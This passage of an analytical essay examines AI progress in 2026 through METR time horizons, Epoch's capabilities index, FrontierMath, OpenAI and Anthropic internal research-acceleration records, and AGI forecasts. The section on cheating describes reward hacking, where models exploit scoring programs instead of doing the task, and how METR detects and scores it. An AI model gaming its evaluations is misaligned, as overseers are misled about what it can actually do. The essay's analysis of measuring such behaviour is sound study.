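That result counts against the expectation that growth would slow early in 2026. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a slower pace "in 2026 or 2027", once reinforcement learning (RL) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. That prediction runs through 2027, so it could still prove correct. In March, a METR researcher guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure them. If Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon doubled every 89 days to four months, it would reach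 roughly 70 to 130 hours by December, so the guess mostly continued the trend. But the 12-hour estimate could itself be wrong by a factor of five.

### Tasks that need judgement

All these horizons come from tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Much of a researcher's work is deciding which questions are worth asking, and a program cannot mark that. METR's November update therefore included tasks that test judgement and are relevant to automating AI research.

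In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These statements are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if the bar is lower than actual usefulness or if the first statement covers a different group of designs. Either way, models have improved at the task but were not yet producing evaluations that METR would clearly want to use.

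In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had given Claude Opus 5.5 a similar test in September, before its release, using a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had already rated (METR, 2026). Tests like this are hard to interpret because when a model and the raters disagree about how strong an objection is, the raters might be wrong, and their ratings are harder to check than a proof.

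These results count against the idea that progress on coding carries over fully to other work. Two ratings a year apart are too few to show how fast the gap is closing. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

METR has also tried a measure that does not rely on pass-or-fail marking. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and a model would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the model is cheaper. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated very roughly that people need 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed.

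Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original. The models gained little even though a program can time a training run exactly, so a task that is easy to score is not necessarily easy for a model. The models also had to find improvements that a community of enthusiasts had missed.

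### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Time horizons come mostly from software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of tasks by combining each model's scores on dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is necessary because models improve so quickly that each test is informative for only a short time. A test cannot distinguish a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or a good model from an excellent one if both score 100%.

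The solution is to link tests through the models that took more than one of them. If models A and B both took an old test, and B and C both took a newer one, then B's results let researchers compare A with C. In simplified form, the statistical model is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the test's difficulty and k how sharply the test separates models. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If k were 0.15, a model 15 points below that level would score about 10% and one 15 points above it about 90%. At 15 points of progress a year, such a test would go from too hard to too easy in two years.

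On Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. A later estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. A two-point difference between versions of an index is weak evidence of acceleration, but it gives no sign of a slowdown.

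Anthropic's models may be improving faster than before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's study of an index that Anthropic uses internally, on which its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR warned that the index measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

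The ECI is broader than METR's suite, but it can include only abilities that somebody has built a test for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on a fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models attempted without external tools, though it had little data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

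### FrontierMath Tier 4

Models can improve so quickly that even a very hard test soon becomes less useful. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best score rose from about 10% to about 25% during 2025. In July of that year, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 even harder problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them.

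In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 math problems. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The test had been in use for about 14 months.

This is strong evidence that language models can do difficult mathematics. It is weaker evidence that they can do mathematical research, because each problem was known to have a definite answer and someone else had decided it was worth solving. The test also cannot measure how much better Astra's successors are, since they cannot score above 100%.

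When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it fixed errors in 42% of the problems. Such errors can make models look less capable than they are. If ten of 50 problems had the wrong answer on file, a perfect mathematician would score 80%, and the scores of successive models would level off there. Critics might mistake that plateau for a limit of the technology.

### Cheating and the 50% bar

A model can also raise its score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses automatic searches and human reviewers to check attempts for it, and in January it removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. It still has to decide how to score the attempts in which it finds cheating.

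That decision can change the result a great deal. The stronger of the two invented models completed eight of the ten eight-hour tasks. If it had cheated on four of those eight, its horizon would be about 16 hours with the four counted as successes, about 10 hours with them left out, and about 7 hours with them counted as failures. None of these is clearly right, because a model that cheats might have been able to do the task without cheating. METR had this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It reported three values and did not consider them robust.

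Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar, since an employee who failed half the time would not be much use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's first estimate for that model was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models.

Marcus is right about the level of the time horizons, but his point has less bearing on their trend. If β is the same across models, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same rate. METR finds that the two trends are very similar, although Opus 4.5 was an exception.

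Nobody has a good measure of time horizons at 99% reliability. The curve implied by Opus 4.5's two figures would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, which is not believable for a model that writes working programs. A few broken tasks can produce such a result, because even a perfect model would appear to fail them. METR says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure reliability at that level. A business that needs a system to be right 99 times in 100 therefore cannot use the chart to judge whether any system is close.

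Even a reliable score would cover only tasks that a program can grade. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this restriction selects for clear-cut work and leaves out the messiness of real jobs. METR partly agrees. It found that models do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of valuable work.

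### What a plateau would look like

METR's chart would show a plateau if several new frontier models had about the same time horizon while the suite still contained longer tasks that they failed. If the models were already at the top of the suite, a flat line would show only that METR had no longer tasks to test them on. The old suite therefore could not have revealed a plateau after May 2026. The November update included longer tasks that could have revealed one, and METR still found exponential improvement.

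A plateau would appear on the ECI as a fall in the yearly gain, say from 14 points to five, that lasted through several releases. The latest estimates of the yearly gain are 14 and 16.4 points. On FrontierMath, a plateau would have kept scores well below 100% on problems that mathematicians had checked, but scores rose to the top of the scale. METR's judgement tasks are too new to show a plateau, though the ratings for designing evaluations have risen.

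None of these series had plateaued as of November 2026. This is good evidence against the claim that language models have stopped improving, but weak evidence that scaling alone is responsible for the gains, because each score reflects everything a developer did, including new algorithms, reinforcement learning and better tools. Marcus thinks much of the recent gain probably came from tools such as code interpreters. The tests cannot show whether he is right, because nobody has run them on models that differ only in scale.

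A future plateau could also be hard to recognise. METR publishes horizons only for public models, so if companies delayed releasing their best models for safety reasons, its chart would flatten even while private models improved. Conversely, horizons on software tasks could keep doubling after progress had stopped in work that nobody can score automatically, such as choosing a research direction.

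## What records of AI use inside AI companies show

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones, and in 2026 some of them began to publish how often this works. The records cover work researchers needed done, including messy tasks that nobody would put in a test. They are also relevant to scaling, because a company whose models help it find better training methods could keep making progress even if data, chips and money stopped growing. Their main weakness is that the companies choose what to count and what to publish.

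### How OpenAI counts a success

On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave monthly success rates for real tasks that members of the company's research organisation asked a coding agent to do. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and uses an AI classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded. It counts only tasks whose outcome it can determine.

METR times people on many of its tasks, whereas OpenAI's task lengths are estimates. Leaving out unclear cases also adds uncertainty. If 30 tasks in 100 clearly succeeded, 30 clearly failed and 40 were unclear, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 30% to 70%.

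OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of 18 November reports that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work. In the table, the rates for answering technical questions and building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and the others come from OpenAI.

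| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

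OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. At the rates in the table, an equal mix of monitoring and serving code would give a success rate of 52%. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the mix, the rate would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. There are signs of such a shift, since OpenAI wrote in its September post that monitoring and technical help in particular grew between January and August. But researchers also began delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which could have lowered the rates.

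In the same post, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The task records support this claim only if the "intern" is allowed a good deal of supervision. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. By October, agents still failed to complete about two-thirds of tasks of that length on their own.

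### Hours in tests, minutes at work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that these records contradict the long time horizons METR finds in its tests. He estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, after allowing for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. His figure is about nine minutes for Google DeepMind, which published a similar chart when it announced Gemini 4 Argon in September. Google's chart covers only one period, so it cannot show a trend. Naam calculates that horizons based on tests are 33 times longer than his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times longer than his estimate for Google.

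The first ratio implies a test-based horizon of 33 × 16 minutes, or 8.8 hours. METR did not measure this horizon. Naam uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours on METR's chart, so a horizon of 8.8 hours would correspond to a model scoring nearly six points higher. The ratio therefore depends on the rule holding for models stronger than those METR has tested.

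A rough check also gives 16 minutes. METR's curve, fitted to OpenAI's two success rates for October, crosses 80% at that length even without Naam's adjustments. The fit treats the two groups of tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. The same calculation for March shows how the horizon changed.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
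|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

These figures are rough because two success rates cannot confirm the shape of a curve, and 16 minutes is far below the range they cover. But they may explain why people read the same records so differently. Naam emphasises that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. Agents improved most on long tasks, where they had been worst, and this raises the 50% horizon much more than the 80% one.

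The 80% horizon is also sensitive to failures that have little to do with task length. If one request in ten fails because the researcher left out something essential, the agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. A better model may do little to prevent such failures. Naam tries to correct for them, but the right correction is uncertain.

Another objection is that OpenAI's estimates may describe specialists, whereas the people METR timed were new to each task. Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. At that ratio, a job recorded as 16 minutes could take one of METR's testers more than two and a half hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to 3.3-fold, or about six months of progress at METR's latest rate. The real correction could be much smaller, because tenfold is the most Naam considers plausible and OpenAI's September post mentions only the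 time "a human" would take.

The two sets of tasks also differ. METR writes complete instructions and uses tasks that a program can mark, while a researcher's request may depend on an earlier conversation or on knowing how the company's systems work. Agents may fail such a request because they lack information an employee would have, which is a good reason not to treat the ratio as an error in METR's measurements. Naam is right, though, that this doesn't help an employer who wants to delegate the work. Even at 50% success, the October horizon of about two hours is far below the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. His argument that progress is slow is weaker, because it relies heavily on the 80% horizon.

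### METR's study at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether Anthropic was making faster progress overall, which success rates on tasks do not show. It published its findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team could see test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and internal surveys, but Anthropic refused a few of its requests for data.

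METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace exactly doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI would have multiplied that by about 1.7.

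The finding surprised many specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog, thezvi, that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The estimate is based partly on the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's internal capability index. Infobae reports that Anthropic earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

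METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older models may have scored worse than they should have, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have shown to work, but doing so cannot take it past the frontier.

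Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that gain. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them quickly in informal polls and because one person's speed does not measure the company's. In a May review, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

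AI can speed up individuals' work a lot while speeding up the company's work only modestly. If AI makes half of the work on a project go 12 times as fast, but the other half, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before, the whole project goes only 1.85 times as fast. Counts of code can also be misleading. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

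OpenAI asked its staff a more useful question: what would they give up to keep their coding agents for three months? The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents do as much as ten without them, each is about 1.7 times as productive. These answers are still only opinions, and the two companies use different models. But the difference between 1.7 and 12 shows how little weight to put on any single survey.

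Anthropic redacted so much of METR's roughly 100-page report that outsiders cannot properly check its conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what is accelerating Anthropic's AI development would expose commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about evidence that its own researchers found hard to interpret.

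The pace also matters for safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### What the acceleration says about scaling

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could still be contributing as much as before, but as a smaller share of progress. Suppose a company's models used to gain ten points a year on some index, five of them from larger training runs. If they now gain 20 points a year and larger runs still supply five, the share from larger runs has fallen from half to a quarter. The extra ten points must come from something else, such as better algorithms, better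 data or more efficient use of chips.

The finding is therefore evidence for rapid progress, but not for the claim that scaling is enough, because finding new methods is different from scaling old ones. AI might even help researchers overcome the limits that critics point to. For example, a language model that cannot learn on the job could still help people invent a system that can. The resulting AGI would not be a scaled-up language model, even though language models contributed a great deal to its development.

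When a company uses inference compute to discover a better algorithm, the method changes, just as it would if the company had hired more researchers to find it. Someone who believes in scaling could correctly point out that this research help depends on computing power, so a chip shortage would slow research as well as training. OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, up from 0.5 in May.

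According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so both findings could be right if Anthropic sharply increased its staff or the computing power it used for experiments. But the more of the acceleration these inputs explain, the less plausible METR's guess that 80% of it comes from AI. Imas and Garicano leave open how much AI contributed, and outsiders can't determine this because of the redactions.

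The arrival of reasoning models may also account for part of the acceleration. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration across the industry, the best fit was one trend for ordinary models and another, two to three times as fast, for reasoning models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so it averages a slower period with a faster one. This change of method would therefore produce some apparent acceleration after October 2025 even if AI had given researchers no help.

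### Whether AI research can feed on itself

Better AI might speed up AI research, which would produce better AI, and so on. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Whether it leads to runaway growth depends on how much of each gain carries over to the next round. In the simplest version, every improvement leads to a further one that is r times as large, so an initial gain of 10% eventually becomes

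10% × (1 + r + r² + …) = 10% / (1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1. If r is 0.5, the total is 20%, and the process dies away. If r is 1, every round adds as much as the last, and if r is above 1 the rounds keep getting larger.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this simple version, that would put r between 0.1 and 0.2, and the 10% gain would grow only to between 11% and 12.5%. He argues that progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, so companies may need better AI just to maintain their present pace. He published the estimate in September, before METR's study, and admitted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

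METR's finding makes a loop as weak as Naam's harder to believe, but does not show that r has reached 1. A useful tool can double the pace of research once and then leave it there. For the loop to sustain itself, the models produced by the faster research must speed up the next round by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. In a July 2026 note for METR, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough. Under the formula, an r of 0.8 and an r of 1.2 give similar results in the first few rounds, so the question is hard to settle from a year of data.

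OpenAI's records do not yet show a strong feedback loop. Agents' running time per researcher rose 11-fold between May and October, but since August 2025 OpenAI's models have improved only slightly faster on its internal capability index than Epoch AI estimates for the industry. The effect may be delayed, because models built with the help of October's agents will appear later. Agents may also remove one bottleneck only to expose another. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time, and that computing power may become a tighter limit.

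The hardest task to automate may be deciding what to try. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up only a minimal part of what agents wrote. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (2026) describes where OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

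These are a few people's recollections, but they suggest that the models have begun to do more than carry out instructions. Researchers also complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close review. One had no confidence that people's ideas would stay better than the models' for long.

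## What surveys and forecasts of AGI say

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive rely on judgement, because neither tests nor company records give a date. Published dates range from 2027 to well beyond 2050. How much weight a forecast deserves depends on who made it, when, what exactly they were predicting, and how well they have predicted AI before.

### Whether researchers expect scaling to be enough

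The most widely quoted survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), one of the field's main scientific societies. The society reported in March 2025 that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about: about 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the share for AGI fell in that range, the 76% figure is based on only about 150 to 260 people.

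Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of the 475 survey respondents thought scaling large language models was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey actually asked about "current AI approaches", which by early 2025 included reinforcement learning and reasoning models. The answers are therefore evidence against reaching AGI by scaling current approaches in general, as well as by scaling language models alone.

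The respondents' other answers suggest what they thought was missing. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, which is close to Gary Marcus's position. They answered when the best time horizon on METR's chart was about an hour at most, and before nearly all the results of 2026. The question also had no deadline, so nobody can check the answers against events.

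Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years, published its third report on 10 November 2026. In *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, Constantin (2026) reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that new, high-quality data is running short and that computing power for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects future gains to come more from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

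The article's headline is stronger than these findings. Longer reasoning is a kind of scaling under the broad claim, so the panel's view counts mainly against ever larger pretraining runs and is not a prediction that AGI is far away. The view is also not fully independent of the AAAI report, because Michael Wooldridge, who chaired AI100, sat on the AAAI panel, and Peter Norvig contributed to both. The AI100 panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

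### When experts expect AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

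News reports can easily drop the "if". Multiplying each figure by 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance of AGI reaches one half only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the medians may come from different people.)

The panel was also predicting its own members' answers, which is not quite the same as predicting AI progress. The Institute once reported 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of 2030. An expert could make that prediction while being certain that most of the panel would reject the scenario. The Institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

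AI Impacts, a research group that surveys authors at the main AI conferences, reports a median forecast of 2042 for human-level AI, based on answers from December 2024. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median date varied greatly with the wording of the question. It was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could do so in every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

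The prediction site Metaculus has two similarly named AGI questions. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the easier question, from about 1,800 people, and October 2032 for the harder one, from about 1,900. The forecasters are volunteers, and both medians predate GPT-6 Astra.

| Forecasters | Date of answers | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, researchers | December 2024 | Human-level AI | 2042 |
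| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if the panel agrees that it exists before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

A median also hides how uncertain and divided the forecasters are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of forecasts still fell far short of AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence was imminent. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and concluded that every group had shortened its estimates in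 recent years and that none was especially reliable.

### Where experts underestimated progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR announced that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours, close to what the panel had expected for the end of the year.

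The same experts' median forecast for reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 3.1 hours to eight in about five and a half months.

The panel underestimated progress in programming too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts forecast a score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, but models reached 33%. The Institute said that recent results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

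These misses were all in the same direction, which is a reason to suspect that the panel's later dates are also too cautious. But they do not prove that 2050 is too late for AGI. Test scores have risen faster than success at real work, and an expert could expect scores to keep rising while doubting that this will lead to AGI.

Long-range forecasts have also moved towards faster progress. In a tournament that closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. The 2026 superforecasters' answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2047. The questions differ, so the comparison is only rough.

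Forecasts usually shift less when the same people are asked twice. The Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Forecasters who think AGI is decades away may still expect AI to matter as much as electricity well before AGI arrives.

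### How AI 2027 fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of rapid AI progress, describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group.

The year 2027 was the group's mode for the arrival of superhuman AI, meaning the single most likely year, but many readers took it as the date by which the group thought superhuman AI would probably exist. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the mode, but there is still an 80% chance that the event happens in another year or never. Co-author Scott Alexander explained at publication, in the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that other members had later medians. He suggested reading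 the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

When the group later compared the scenario with events, it found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this average came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group estimated that AI's contribution to AI research, which drives the whole scenario, was only 17% of what it had predicted. Company revenue was at 80% of the predicted level, and one of the scenario's authors replied that it had since passed that level.

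The group's forecasts then moved later, and afterwards earlier. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it predicted less speed-up from AI before that point. Some news articles described this as a dramatic retreat. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their medians had shifted gradually. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

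METR's November study of Anthropic then changed the group's forecasts much more. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* predicted it would five months from now. In the earlier comparison, the speedup was at 17% of the prediction. Either AI's help to research grew extremely fast during 2026, or the estimates are too uncertain for either figure to be trusted much.

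### From a trend to a date

The AI Futures Project's main model starts by using METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) developers would need to build an Automated Coder. The term means a system so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the best AI model has a horizon of 12 hours, an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 1,200 hours, and the horizon grows in proportion to effective compute. Developers would then need 100 times more effective compute, which would take two years if effective compute grew tenfold a year. The actual forecasting model also accounts for AI speeding up the search for better algorithms, so effective compute grows faster over time and the forecast date is earlier.

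*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) contains the latest forecast, which concerns a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company would rather have a SAR working alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone substantially slows development on purpose. Before METR's report, Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

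Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. They then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste, or judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI raises their productivity | Mid-2028 |
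| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the main model's simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement among these methods is less impressive than the table suggests, because several depend on the same information about Anthropic. The Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the company's internal index rose by about 29 points a year after October 2025, compared with about 15 before. If the faster rise came partly from catching up with competitors, several of the dates would be too early. The estimate based on staff productivity relies on the kind of self-reports that METR considers very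 weak evidence.

Another problem with the February date is that it relies on the small minority of the model's simulated futures that happened to match the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had given under a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. In the typical matching future, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI researchers' complaints that agents lack taste. When the group also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the model gave a later date.

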